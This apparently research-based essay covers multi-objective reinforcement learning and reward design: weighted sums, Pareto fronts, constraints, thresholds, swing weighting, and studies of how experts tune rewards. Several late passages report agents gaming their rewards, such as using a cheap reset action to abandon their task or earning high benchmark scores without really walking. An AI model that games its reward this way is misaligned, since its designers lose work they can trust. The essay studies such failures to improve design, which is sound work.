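Some sensible compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever weights the designer chooses. Suppose an agent has to settle in one of three towns for the rest of its life. Each town offers a different combination of health and wealth, each scored from 0 to 100. A health score of 0 means severe chronic illness, not death.

| Life | Health | Wealth |
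|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 0 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 |
| Rich | 0 | 100 |

All three lives are Pareto-optimal, because moving from one to another always gains some of one attribute and loses some of the other. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Many people would pick the balanced life, but an agent with a linear utility function never will. If the weights are $w$ on health and $1-w$ on wealth, the healthy life scores $100w$, the rich life scores $100(1-w)$, and the balanced life scores

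$$45w + 45(1-w) = 45$$

At least one of the two weights is 0.5 or more, so the better of the two extremes always scores at least 50.

A graph with health along the bottom and wealth up the side shows why. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best outcome is the last one that a ruler held at that slope crosses as it slides outwards. The line between the two extremes runs through (50, 50), and the balanced life lies below that line. At any slope, the ruler crosses the balanced life before at least one of the extremes, so the balanced life is never last. If it were (55, 55), the front would bulge outwards and equal weights would select it.

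Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical explanation of this kind for engineers, who often try many sets of weights to map out the available compromises. They also described how evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced compromises, even when the front bulges outwards. For example, if the most wealth an agent can have at health $H$ is $100 - H^2/100$, health weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lead to a health of about 6, 21, 50, 100 and 100.

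In 2008 Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised the same objection in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one of their test problems, a submarine can collect one of ten treasures. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one move to reach, while the richest is worth 124 and takes 19. All ten are Pareto-optimal, but a weighted sum is always highest for either the nearest or the richest. If each move subtracts 6.8 points, the submarine goes for the richest treasure, but at 6.9 points it takes the nearest. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lists such jumps among the drawbacks of linear methods, along with their failure to find balanced solutions.

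### Tossing a coin between the extremes

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the balanced life isn't such a good compromise. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the healthy and the rich life, its expected health and expected wealth are both 50, which is better than the balanced life's 45 on each. The fungibility theorem assumes that the agent can mix its options in this way, and once it can, the balanced life is no longer Pareto-optimal.

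Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in many learning problems an agent can get the benefit of such mixtures without tossing a coin at the start. Their result covers stationary policies, in which the probability of each action depends only on the agent's current state, in problems that go on forever with a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states and actions. They showed that the expected results of these policies form a convex set, although researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set could have dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

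One way to see this is to count how often the agent does each thing. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. If that action earns $r_i(s,a)$ towards goal $i$, the expected total for the goal is

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

The counts must satisfy linear equations that describe how the agent moves between states. If two sets of counts satisfy these equations, so does their average, and its totals lie halfway between theirs. If $d(s,a)$ is the averaged count for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent can produce these counts by taking $a$ in $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$.

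Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) discuss a simple case in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that can be applied to an agent choosing how to spend each day. Resting all day gives 3 units of health, trading all day gives 3 units of wealth, and half a day of each gives 1 unit of both. An agent that always splits its day gets 1 unit of each per day. If it instead tosses a coin each morning to decide between resting and trading, it averages 1.5 units of each. The coin toss works better here because the agent lives through both kinds of day, so its totals even out.

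Still, no weight singles out this policy. The agent rests every day if the weight on health is above 0.5 and trades every day if it is below. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of resting and trading scores 1.5 a day, including never resting. Lu and colleagues found that this is typical. Almost all weights lead to a policy without randomness, while almost all Pareto-optimal results require some.

They solve this by adding a curved bonus for varied behaviour. Park and colleagues use a common bonus of this kind, which makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's weighted score and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the weights are equal, the agent rests on 49.8% of days and trades on 49.8%. Raising the health weight to 0.51 changes this to 64% and 35%, whereas without the bonus the agent would rest every day. The agent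 can reach the compromises between the extremes, but it no longer maximises a plain weighted sum.

### Averaging outcomes or averaging utility

The agent in the three-towns example chooses only once. If it tosses a coin, it will be either healthy and penniless or rich and ill, and will never experience the average of (50, 50). Whether the toss is better than the balanced life therefore depends on when the averaging takes place. Let $v$ be the list of amounts the agent ends up with, and $f$ its utility function. The two possibilities are

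$$f(\mathbb{E}[v]) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[f(v)]$$

The first is the utility of the average outcome, and the second is the average utility of the outcomes. With the utility √(H × W), they give opposite advice:

| Choice | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 0 |
| Balanced life | 45 | 45 |

Researchers call the average utility of individual outcomes the expected scalarised return, and the utility of the average outcome the scalarised expected return. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates the first with a patient whose treatment trades the chance of a cure against side effects. The patient goes through the treatment once, and gains nothing from a good average across all patients. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement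 Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second with a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling overall and can tolerate an occasional slow day.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a daily traveller may want to balance time, cost and comfort over a long period or on every single journey, depending on the situation. Similarly, an owner of 1,000 agents that pool their food and medicine could send half to gather food and half to gather medicine. But if the agents collect health and wealth for themselves, the healthy ones can't give their health to the sick ones, so each agent needs both.

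When utility is linear, the two calculations always give the same number, so a designer who uses fixed weights never has to choose between them and may not notice that there is a choice.

Expected utility theory averages utilities, so the three-towns example is not an objection to the theory itself. A curved utility function can select the balanced life even if it adds separate terms for health and wealth. With √H + √W, each extreme has a utility of 10 and the balanced life has 13.4. The coin toss has an expected utility of 10, so the agent chooses the balanced town.

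### Whether one reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that intelligence and its abilities can result from maximising a single reward. They held that this reward can represent several goals through "weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases, which they expected a general solution to cover too.

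Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss compromises like the balanced life. They also argue that lists of rewards, rather than single rewards, are the more general case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists can handle a single reward, but not the reverse.

Separate rewards also help when preferences change. If the trading agent has learned only the combined value of each action, with a point of health worth 5 coins, it has to learn again when its owner raises that value to 10. An agent that has learned to predict health and coins separately can immediately recombine its predictions using the new weight. If it has also learned which behaviour suits that weight, it can switch to that behaviour without further learning.

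A list of rewards also makes mistakes easier to explain. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase. If it has learned only one combined value, it can report that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With separate values, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it too much weight.

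Vamplew and colleagues find further support in biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and avoiding pain, and these work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger does not. This is good evidence that brains keep several signals apart, but weaker evidence that no single measure could rank an animal's choices, because biologists' models combine food and danger into one measure, reproductive value.

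"Reward is enough" also has a defence that doesn't depend on weighted sums. Silver and colleagues say that one reward can represent risk-averse utilities too. In the three-towns example, the designer could reward the agent's choice with √(H × W), which is 45 for the balanced town and 0 for the others. If the agent gathers health and wealth over many days, the designer could use the same formula for a reward at the end, provided the agent keeps track of both running totals.

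The tasks a single reward can express therefore depend on the information it can use. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies, based on the expected total each policy earns on each goal. They prove that if any single reward of this kind reproduces the ranking, a weighted sum of the rewards for the separate goals does too. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but requires comparisons only among the gambles that the agent's policies can produce.

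It follows that, except in trivial cases, no single reward of this kind can express any of these four rankings:

- by the goal on which a policy does worst
- by one goal first, with the others only breaking ties
- by how many goals reach a set level
- by one goal, once another has reached a set level

No single reward can produce the worst-goal ranking for the agent that rests or trades each day. Always resting earns 3 on one goal and 0 on the other per day, so its lower score is 0. Always trading also has a lower score of 0. Choosing between them at random has a lower score of 1.5, so the worst-goal ranking puts it above both. But any single reward gives the random policy a total halfway between the totals of the other two, so it can't beat both of them.

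The theorem matters less if the designer wants only one particular policy and doesn't care how the others rank. A designer can make any stationary policy without randomness optimal, for instance by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate reasonably chose the stricter test because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Rewarding a prescribed policy requires the designer to know in advance what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the agent is meant to work out. Adding running totals to the state is another way to avoid the theorem's limit, but it changes the problem and can make it much larger.

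### Weighted sums in current learning methods

Hayes and colleagues observed in 2021 that most research still assumed either a single goal or a simple linear combination of goals. Weighted sums remain standard in much of the newer work designed for several goals. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) present D³PO, which trains one neural network to follow whatever weights the user gives it. They state that it uses only weighted sums (linear scalarisation), like the standard methods they compare it with.

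D³PO limits the size of the update for each goal separately before weighting the updates and adding them together. If an action turns out 10 points better than expected for health and 9 points worse for wealth, adding the two first, with equal weights of 0.5, leaves a learning signal of only 0.5. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the updates for different goals conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that adding too early could cancel 60% to 65% of the signal.

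Ambadkar and colleagues measured the size of the region of outcomes that each method's policies could match or beat. D³PO's region was about two and a half times as large as the best competitor's for a simulated four-legged robot with two goals, and about 13% larger for a one-legged robot. Better training can therefore achieve a lot without giving up weighted sums. Ambadkar and colleagues cite the convexity result in support of their approach, but acknowledge that no linear method can reach the parts of a front that curve inwards. One of their two main measures is the average weighted score over many sets of weights, and finding the balanced life would not raise it.

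Other recent methods do use curved scores. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted Chebyshev score, which rates an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is (100, 100) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 100 for either extreme and 55 for the balanced life, so the balanced life ranks first. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses welfare functions that favour an even spread across goals, and learns a set of policies to suit different users.

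A curved score doesn't always make a difference. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2024), Williams trained small language models on separate ratings for twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. Williams combined the ratings in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the lowest rating and a product. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting versions of GPT-2-medium, the differences between these methods were no larger than noise. This may be partly because the ratings for some principles were fairly strongly correlated. If a good answer is usually both relevant and helpful, there are few hard trade-offs, as with the test scores and grades in Dawes's studies.

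### A limit on health instead of a weight

A designer can also set a minimum for one attribute and maximise the other. If the agent's health must be at least 40, the rich life is excluded. Of the two remaining lives, the balanced one has more wealth, so the agent chooses it without using any weights.

A constrained Markov decision process extends this idea to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent maximises its expected total of one quantity while keeping the expected totals of others within set limits. For health and wealth, the problem is

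$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[W] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[H] \ge 40$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Here the limit applies to average health, which brings back the problem with the coin toss. An agent that takes the healthy life with probability 0.4 and the rich life otherwise has an expected health of 40 and an expected wealth of 60. This satisfies the limit and beats the balanced life's wealth of 45, but leaves the agent with a 60% chance of having no health at all. To get the balanced life, the designer has to apply the limit to every outcome instead of the average.

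A limit implies a weight, though the designer doesn't have to choose it. Take the smooth front from before, where the most wealth available is $100 - H^2/100$. At a health of 40 the agent can have 84 coins, and raising the limit by one point would cost it about 0.8 coins. This is the limit's shadow price. It is equal to the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the number for which the unconstrained problem

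$$\max_H\; W(H) + \lambda\,(H - 40)$$

has its solution exactly at the limit. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.8 on health and 1 on wealth would make the same choice. The two agents differ once health becomes easier or harder to get:

| Wealth available at health $H$ | Limit of 40: health and wealth | Shadow price | Fixed weight of 0.8: health and wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 - H^2/100$ | 40 and 84 | 0.8 | 40 and 84 |
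| $100 - H^2/200$ (health is cheaper) | 40 and 92 | 0.4 | 80 and 68 |
| $100 - H^2/50$ (health is dearer) | 40 and 68 | 1.6 | 20 and 92 |

When health is expensive, the limit protects the agent, whereas its health falls to 20 under the fixed weight. When health is cheap, the fixed weight may be better, because the agent with a limit spends nothing on additional health, however little it costs.

A learning program can find the multiplier by raising it when health is below the limit and lowering it when health is above. In the original case above, an agent with multiplier $\lambda$ chooses a health of $50\lambda$. If the program starts at 0.5 and adds 0.01 for each missing point of health, health rises from 25 to 32.5 and then to about 36, and the multiplier approaches 0.8. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) lists several algorithms for constrained problems, including RCPO, which adjusts a multiplier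 in this way, and CRPO, which pursues the main goal while the agent is within its limits and corrects the violation when it is not.

Adjusting a multiplier doesn't work for the three towns, because the agent is still maximising a weighted sum for any value of the multiplier. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent picks the rich life and breaks the limit, so the program raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent picks the healthy life, so the program lowers $\lambda$. The agent alternates between these two lives and never settles on the balanced one. The designer needs a method that discards the options below the limit before comparing the rest.

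The problem can also determine the weights when the designer wants the lowest-scoring goal to score as high as possible. Park and colleagues show that the best policy by this standard has a corresponding set of weights, the ones that minimize the highest achievable weighted sum. Suppose resting earns 4 units of health a day and trading earns 2 units of wealth. The agent should rest on a third of its days and trade on the others, which earns it an average of 4/3 units of each per day. The corresponding weights are 1/3 on health and 2/3 on wealth, so the goal that is harder to achieve gets the larger weight. Resting and trading score the same at these weights, so the weights alone don't determine how often the agent should rest.

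### Arbitrary and impossible limits

Someone still has to choose the limit, and a small change in it can have a large effect. With a minimum health of 45, the agent chooses the balanced life. With a minimum of 46, only the healthy life qualifies, which leaves the agent with no wealth. The agent also places no value on extra safety once it is within the limit. If the trading agent may accept any risk of death up to 5%, it will choose a road with a 4.9% risk over a safe one for one extra coin. A finite survival weight would prevent this.

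Sometimes no option meets the limit. If the agent falls ill and can choose only between (30, 10) and (20, 80), a program that requires a health of 40 has no answer. A method called thresholded lexicographic ordering avoids this. Gábor and colleagues proposed it in 1998, and Dornheim describes how it works. The agent treats every amount above the threshold as equal to the threshold, compares options on the capped attribute, and uses the next attribute to break ties:

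| Life | Health, capped at 40 | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40 | 0 |
| Balanced | 40 | 45 |
| Rich | 0 | 100 |

The healthy and balanced lives tie on health, so the balanced life wins on wealth. A strict health-first ranking would have chosen the healthy life. When the agent is ill, it takes (30, 10), the option closest to the threshold. It can still make a choice, but it gives up 70 units of wealth for 10 points of health and remains below the threshold.

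### Thresholds when actions can fail

Thresholds cause more trouble when an agent acts in stages and chance affects each one. In their 2020 paper, Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem called Space Traders. A ship has to deliver a cargo to another planet and return with the payment. It can take a slow, safe route, a direct route with pirates, or an instant but unreliable teleporter:

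| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The aim is to minimize the average time while completing at least 88% of missions. The best plan without random choices is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units on average, since a tenth of the ships never make the return trip.

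A weighted sum can't select the best single plan because, like the balanced life, it lies inside the line between two others. Going out by teleporter and returning indirectly has an 85% success rate and takes 8.5 units, while taking the indirect route both ways has a 100% success rate and takes 22. Using the teleporter plan on 65% of missions and the indirect plan on the rest succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. This mix succeeds more often and takes less time than the best single plan, though Vamplew and colleagues note that people often prefer consistent results to such varied behaviour.

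An agent that applies the threshold at each step doesn't find the best plan either. Once it reaches the other planet, it always takes the direct route home, which is faster than the indirect route and has a 90% chance of success, above the 88% threshold. With a direct return, going out directly gives an overall success rate of only 81%, and teleporting out gives 76.5%. The agent therefore has to go out by the indirect route, which gives the same 90% success rate as the best plan but takes 19.9 units instead of 14.5.

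The agent makes this mistake because at the other planet it considers only its chances from there. Whether the return trip can be risky depends on how many ships were lost on the way out, and a ship that has arrived safely has no record of those losses. Applying the threshold to each mission separately would not help, because a mission either succeeds or fails, so only the completely safe plan, which takes 22 units, would qualify.

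Ding and colleagues tested how often learning programs make this mistake. They ran the basic threshold method 20 times, with 20,000 missions per run, and it settled on the best plan only once. In 13 runs it ended with the inferior plan described above, and in two it ended with a plan that succeeded only 85% of the time. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which makes the program's estimates more stable, all 20 runs ended with the inferior plan.

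They then tried several remedies:

| Method | Runs that found the best plan, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Basic threshold method | 1 |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 10 |
| The same penalty, with the learning rate reduced to zero | 20 |
| The same penalty, with an extra stop on the direct outward route | 0 |
| Keeping statistics on missions that never reach the current planet | 15 |

The penalty worked because it gave the agent a record of the risk it had already taken, but it failed after a small change to the map. Estimation errors also do more harm with a threshold than with a weighted sum. If two routes have nearly equal weighted scores, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. But with a threshold of 88%, an agent that estimates the teleporter's 85% chance of success as 89% will accept a route it should reject.

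Vamplew and colleagues suggest methods that score a whole plan, so the agent can compare the plan's overall success rate with the threshold. With three routes on each of two legs, there are nine plans that don't choose routes at random, and a program can check them all. With ten legs there would be 59,049, so the program would have to search only some of them and might miss the best one.

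## What goes wrong when designers tune weights by hand

Even when some set of weights would select the right option, people often fail to find it. Suppose the trading agent's owner says that health matters twice as much as wealth. A designer can't turn this into a formula without knowing which amounts of health and wealth the owner had in mind. If the designer gives the whole range of health twice the weight of the whole range of wealth, the exchange rate depends on the two ranges:

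| Range of health | Range of wealth | Value of a health point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 250 coins | 5 coins |
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 1,000 coins | 20 coins |
| 50 to 70 | 100 to 250 coins | 15 coins |

At 5 coins per health point, the agent takes the usual trip, as in the original example. At 15 or 20 coins per point, it stays at home even when the road is perfectly safe. The trip earns 150 coins but leaves the agent with 15 fewer health points than resting would, and the agent values those points at 225 or 300 coins.

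### Swing weighting

Decision analysts use swing weighting to remove this ambiguity. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) defines a swing weight by how important an attribute's change from worst to best is, compared with the same change in the other attributes. Suppose the agent's options run from 50 to 70 health and from 100 to 250 coins. The owner imagines an agent with 50 health and 100 coins, and decides whether 20 more health points or 150 more coins would be the greater improvement. If the owner picks the coins, that swing scores 100. If the owner then judges the health swing to be two-thirds as important, it scores 67. Dividing each score by its range gives weights of 3.35 per health point and 0.67 per coin, so a health point is worth about 5 coins.

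Health now has 40% of the total weight, down from 67% when the ranges were 0 to 100 for health and 0 to 250 for coins. The designer should change each weight in proportion to its attribute's range, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

People usually adjust their weights by less than this. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted too little with both methods they tested. Monat reports their results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. The values ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

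Fischer compared three methods of weighting attributes in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, people who rated importance directly scored 0.12 on the index of range sensitivity, those who used swing weights scored 0.62, and those who stated trade-offs between attributes scored from 0.63 to 0.78. But the trade-off method put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two did, so it may have a bias of its own.

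*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) examined the complaint that importance ratings ignore the available options, and Monat lists its result as negligible sensitivity. One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Someone who rates health above money may be thinking of the difference between being well and being seriously ill, so learning that today's options differ by only 20 points gives them no reason to change that rating. Beattie and Baron's experiments fit this explanation. The range made no difference in five of the six. The exception used invented scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so the stated range was their only guide to what a point meant.

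Monat's example of a car buyer shows how this can lead to a bad decision. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style:

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

If the buyer rescales each attribute so that the best of the three cars gets 10 and the worst gets 0, the Cavalier wins with 7.0, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord, because a saving of \$200 outweighs everything else. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, apparently by mistake.) The Accord wins clearly with fully corrected weights. But the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, with the partly corrected weights that match an index of 0.62, the value Fischer found for swing weighting.

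Monat prefers that the buyer set the ends of each scale from experience. If a buyer considers \$4,000 an excellent price for a television and \$6,000 a terrible one, sets costing \$5,050 and \$5,200 score 4.75 and 4.0 instead of 10 and 0. Ordinary importance ratings can then serve as weights, provided the buyer had the same extremes in mind when giving them.

An agent needs fixed scales even more than a car buyer does, because its options keep changing. Suppose a program rescales health and wealth for each decision, so that the best option on each gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then applies weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Resting is better for health and the trip is better for wealth, so resting scores 2/3 and the trip scores 1/3. The agent would rest even if the trip paid a million coins.

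### The right penalty for thirst

Designers sometimes have to use weights that differ from their actual priorities to get an agent to act on those priorities. This matters most for agents that learn from rewards, because the weights determine what the agent learns as well as what it chooses.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulated agent on a 6-by-6 grid with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. The agent's fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing it to eat.

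Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents learned over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This reward function led to the highest average fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied the fitness measure, with 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, did very poorly. Whichever two numbers were used for fed and hungry, the reward still did worse than many that also took thirst into account.

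The best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. The learning method, Q-learning, would eventually find the best behaviour without this penalty, but that can take longer than the agent's lifetime. The penalty gives the agent a reason to drink before it has learned that drinking makes eating possible. It compensates for slow learning, just as the credit of 910 coins compensated for a planning horizon that was too short.

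The penalty also has to be the right size. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than none. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this so heavily that its fitness suffered. A designer could hardly have arrived at 0.04 by asking how important water is. One who cares only about food would choose zero, and one who thinks water is essential might choose a penalty as high as the weight on food.

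The two values for a fed agent are harder to interpret because the reward is higher when the agent is thirsty than when it is not. No weighted sum of hunger and thirst could therefore reproduce all four values. But the agents were fed so rarely that Singh and colleagues ignored these cases when they calculated the thirst penalty.

### Experts at work

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a version of the same world to study how people tune rewards. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best agent they could. Each participant chose four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings. The score was the number of steps the agent spent fed in 200-step episodes.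 The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 one.

A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry was easy to write and described the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other guidance, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each final reward, so that poor learning couldn't explain a bad result. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so more than half of the experts had described a different task from the one they meant.

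The main cause was that participants ranked situations by how good they seemed, as 83% of them did at some point. One chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent adds up its rewards over time, and its best strategy here is to stay at the water and drink forever. This happens even though the rewards rank the situations in an order that looks sensible, with being fed and not thirsty the best and being hungry and thirsty the worst. Food can be nine steps away on the small grid, and thirst returns after ten steps on average. An agent that reached the food without becoming thirsty could eat about ten times, and each meal would earn it at most 0.7 more than a drink, for a total gain of at most 7. It would then walk back thirsty for nine steps, each earning 1.3 less than a drink, for a total loss of nearly 12.

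Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. A designer who adds a survival bonus to every day's score overlooks the same thing.

Participants also overfitted their rewards, choosing numbers that suited one algorithm or setting but did badly with others. Booth and colleagues retested every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if another of that person's rewards beat it by at least 4 fed steps per episode with any of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted. One person had abandoned a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with one algorithm and submitted one that gave 0.2.

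The reported 68% is the rate among those 22 people, and it would be 50% among all 30. The test is also easy to fail, because participants fail if they could have got one better result with an algorithm they never meant to use.

The computational part of the study is stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents performed with each, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. Changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by participants, and agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

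For two of those algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain one that gives 1 for being fed. So the thirst penalty that helped Singh and colleagues' agents compensates for the weaknesses of a particular learner rather than reflecting a fact about hunger and thirst. A better learner may not need it.

Faulty weights can also do more harm in a more capable agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes and its success at the intended task drops sharply. A designer who tuned the weights by watching a weak agent would have no warning of this drop.

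### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

A driving program's weight on collisions implies an acceptable crash rate, even if the designer never chose one. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 20 points if it crashes and scores 0 if it stays parked. Driving then scores higher than parking if the car averages more than 20 km between crashes. On 10 km trips where any crash happens halfway, the car could crash on almost 40% of them and still meet that standard. If the penalty were only 4 points, a car that drove 5 km and crashed would score 1 point, more than if it had stayed parked. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at a million points.

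*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2023) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined 10 in detail. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to compare the scores of a car that crashed halfway to its destination and a car that never left its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher score.

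The researchers then worked out each function's break-even risk, as in the trading agent's choice between resting and travelling, and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would score driving above staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where crashes matter less. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all the projects used in training. But the gap is too large for even substantial errors to close.

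When Knox and colleagues asked the designers how they had chosen their numbers, all eight teams that described the process said they had written a linear reward function, then adjusted its weights or attributes until the program learned to drive satisfactorily. Designers using this method should notice a car that drives in circles to collect points. They are less likely to notice that the function scores a crash higher than staying parked, because they judge the driving they see and not the options the car didn't take.

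A small collision penalty has a practical use in training. An untrained agent crashes often, so a severe penalty can teach it to stay parked instead of learning to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true weight first, training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. They also propose measuring rewards in money, which would let a designer compare the collision penalty with what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

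### Letting a program do the tuning

A computer can test far more weights than a person. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) continues the work of Singh and colleagues. Its agent has four artificial needs, related to seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it and operating a door. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a rate at which it returns, so the program has to search for 12 numbers. The agent earns reward by reducing a weighted penalty that grows with the square of each need.

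The same researchers had earlier designed such a reward by hand. When they gave the agents an action that reset their needs at little or no penalty, the agents learned to use it and stopped doing their task, although the task would have earned them more reward. A search can reject only weights whose faults appear while it is running, and the new study adds a reset action with no penalty after the search has finished. Its title indicates that the shortcut defeats the searched reward too.

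Language models can also write reward functions and revise them after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods for doing this on simulated robots. In one round of a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions, and the robots trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought smaller improvements, probably because most of the functions were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the coefficients. Only four of the 30 refinements tested on these methods clearly helped.

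The models were doing much the same trial and error as the experts, only faster. They also relied on someone else's definition of success, which could be just as faulty. For the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two researchers who watched them judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned similar scores. Two raters are very few, but the scripts' scores don't depend on raters, and they show that a robot can earn a high benchmark reward without really walking.

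### Goals that compete for control

In *Towards self-organising action selection*, Humphrys objects to estimating an action's value with a weighted sum and then adjusting the weights until they look fair, citing Tyrrell's work as an example. He instead gives each goal its own small learning program and its own reward. One program might earn reward only for finding food, and another only for getting away from predators. At each step, every program outputs an action and a number $W$, and the robot takes the action with the highest $W$.

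The goals learn these numbers from what they lose when they don't get their way. Let $P$ be the value that a goal expected from its own action, and $A$ the value it actually got, including its future prospects. After each defeat the goal updates its number:

$$W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)W + \alpha(P - A)$$

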